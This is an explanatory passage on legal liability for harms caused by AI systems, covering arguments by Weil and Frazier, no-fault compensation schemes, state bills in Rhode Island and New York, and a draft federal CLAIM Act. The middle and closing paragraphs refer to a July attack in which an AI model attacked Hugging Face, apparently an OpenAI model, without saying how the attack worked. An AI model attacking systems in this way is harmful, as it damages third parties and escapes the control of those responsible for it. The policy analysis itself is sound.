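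*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) summarises the case against relying on lawsuits made by Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier thinks it is too early to apply existing liability law because norms for AI are still forming. He also fears that differing state rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Uniform federal rules would resolve the problem of differing state rules. The argument about unsettled norms is stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because a court needs settled norms to decide who was careless.

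In a commentary for LawAI, Weil expects AI harms to be fairly easy to trace to particular systems and their developers. The July attack is mixed evidence for this. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, which a criminal running a downloaded model would not do. For such cases, ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a scheme that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. Such a scheme would help a hospital whose attacker is never found, but it would give developers little reason to be careful unless the riskier ones paid more into it.

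Legislators have begun to consider making developers liable for what their systems do. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make the developer liable, however careful it had been, for AI conduct that would be wrongful in a human, provided no user or intermediary had intended the conduct or been negligent. In Congress, Trahan has circulated a draft, the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue developers in such cases without displacing state law. In November, Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) covered a Harvard forum where scholars discussed how government should respond to the July attack. Hugging Face has said it does not plan to sue for now, so no court has yet had to decide who is liable.
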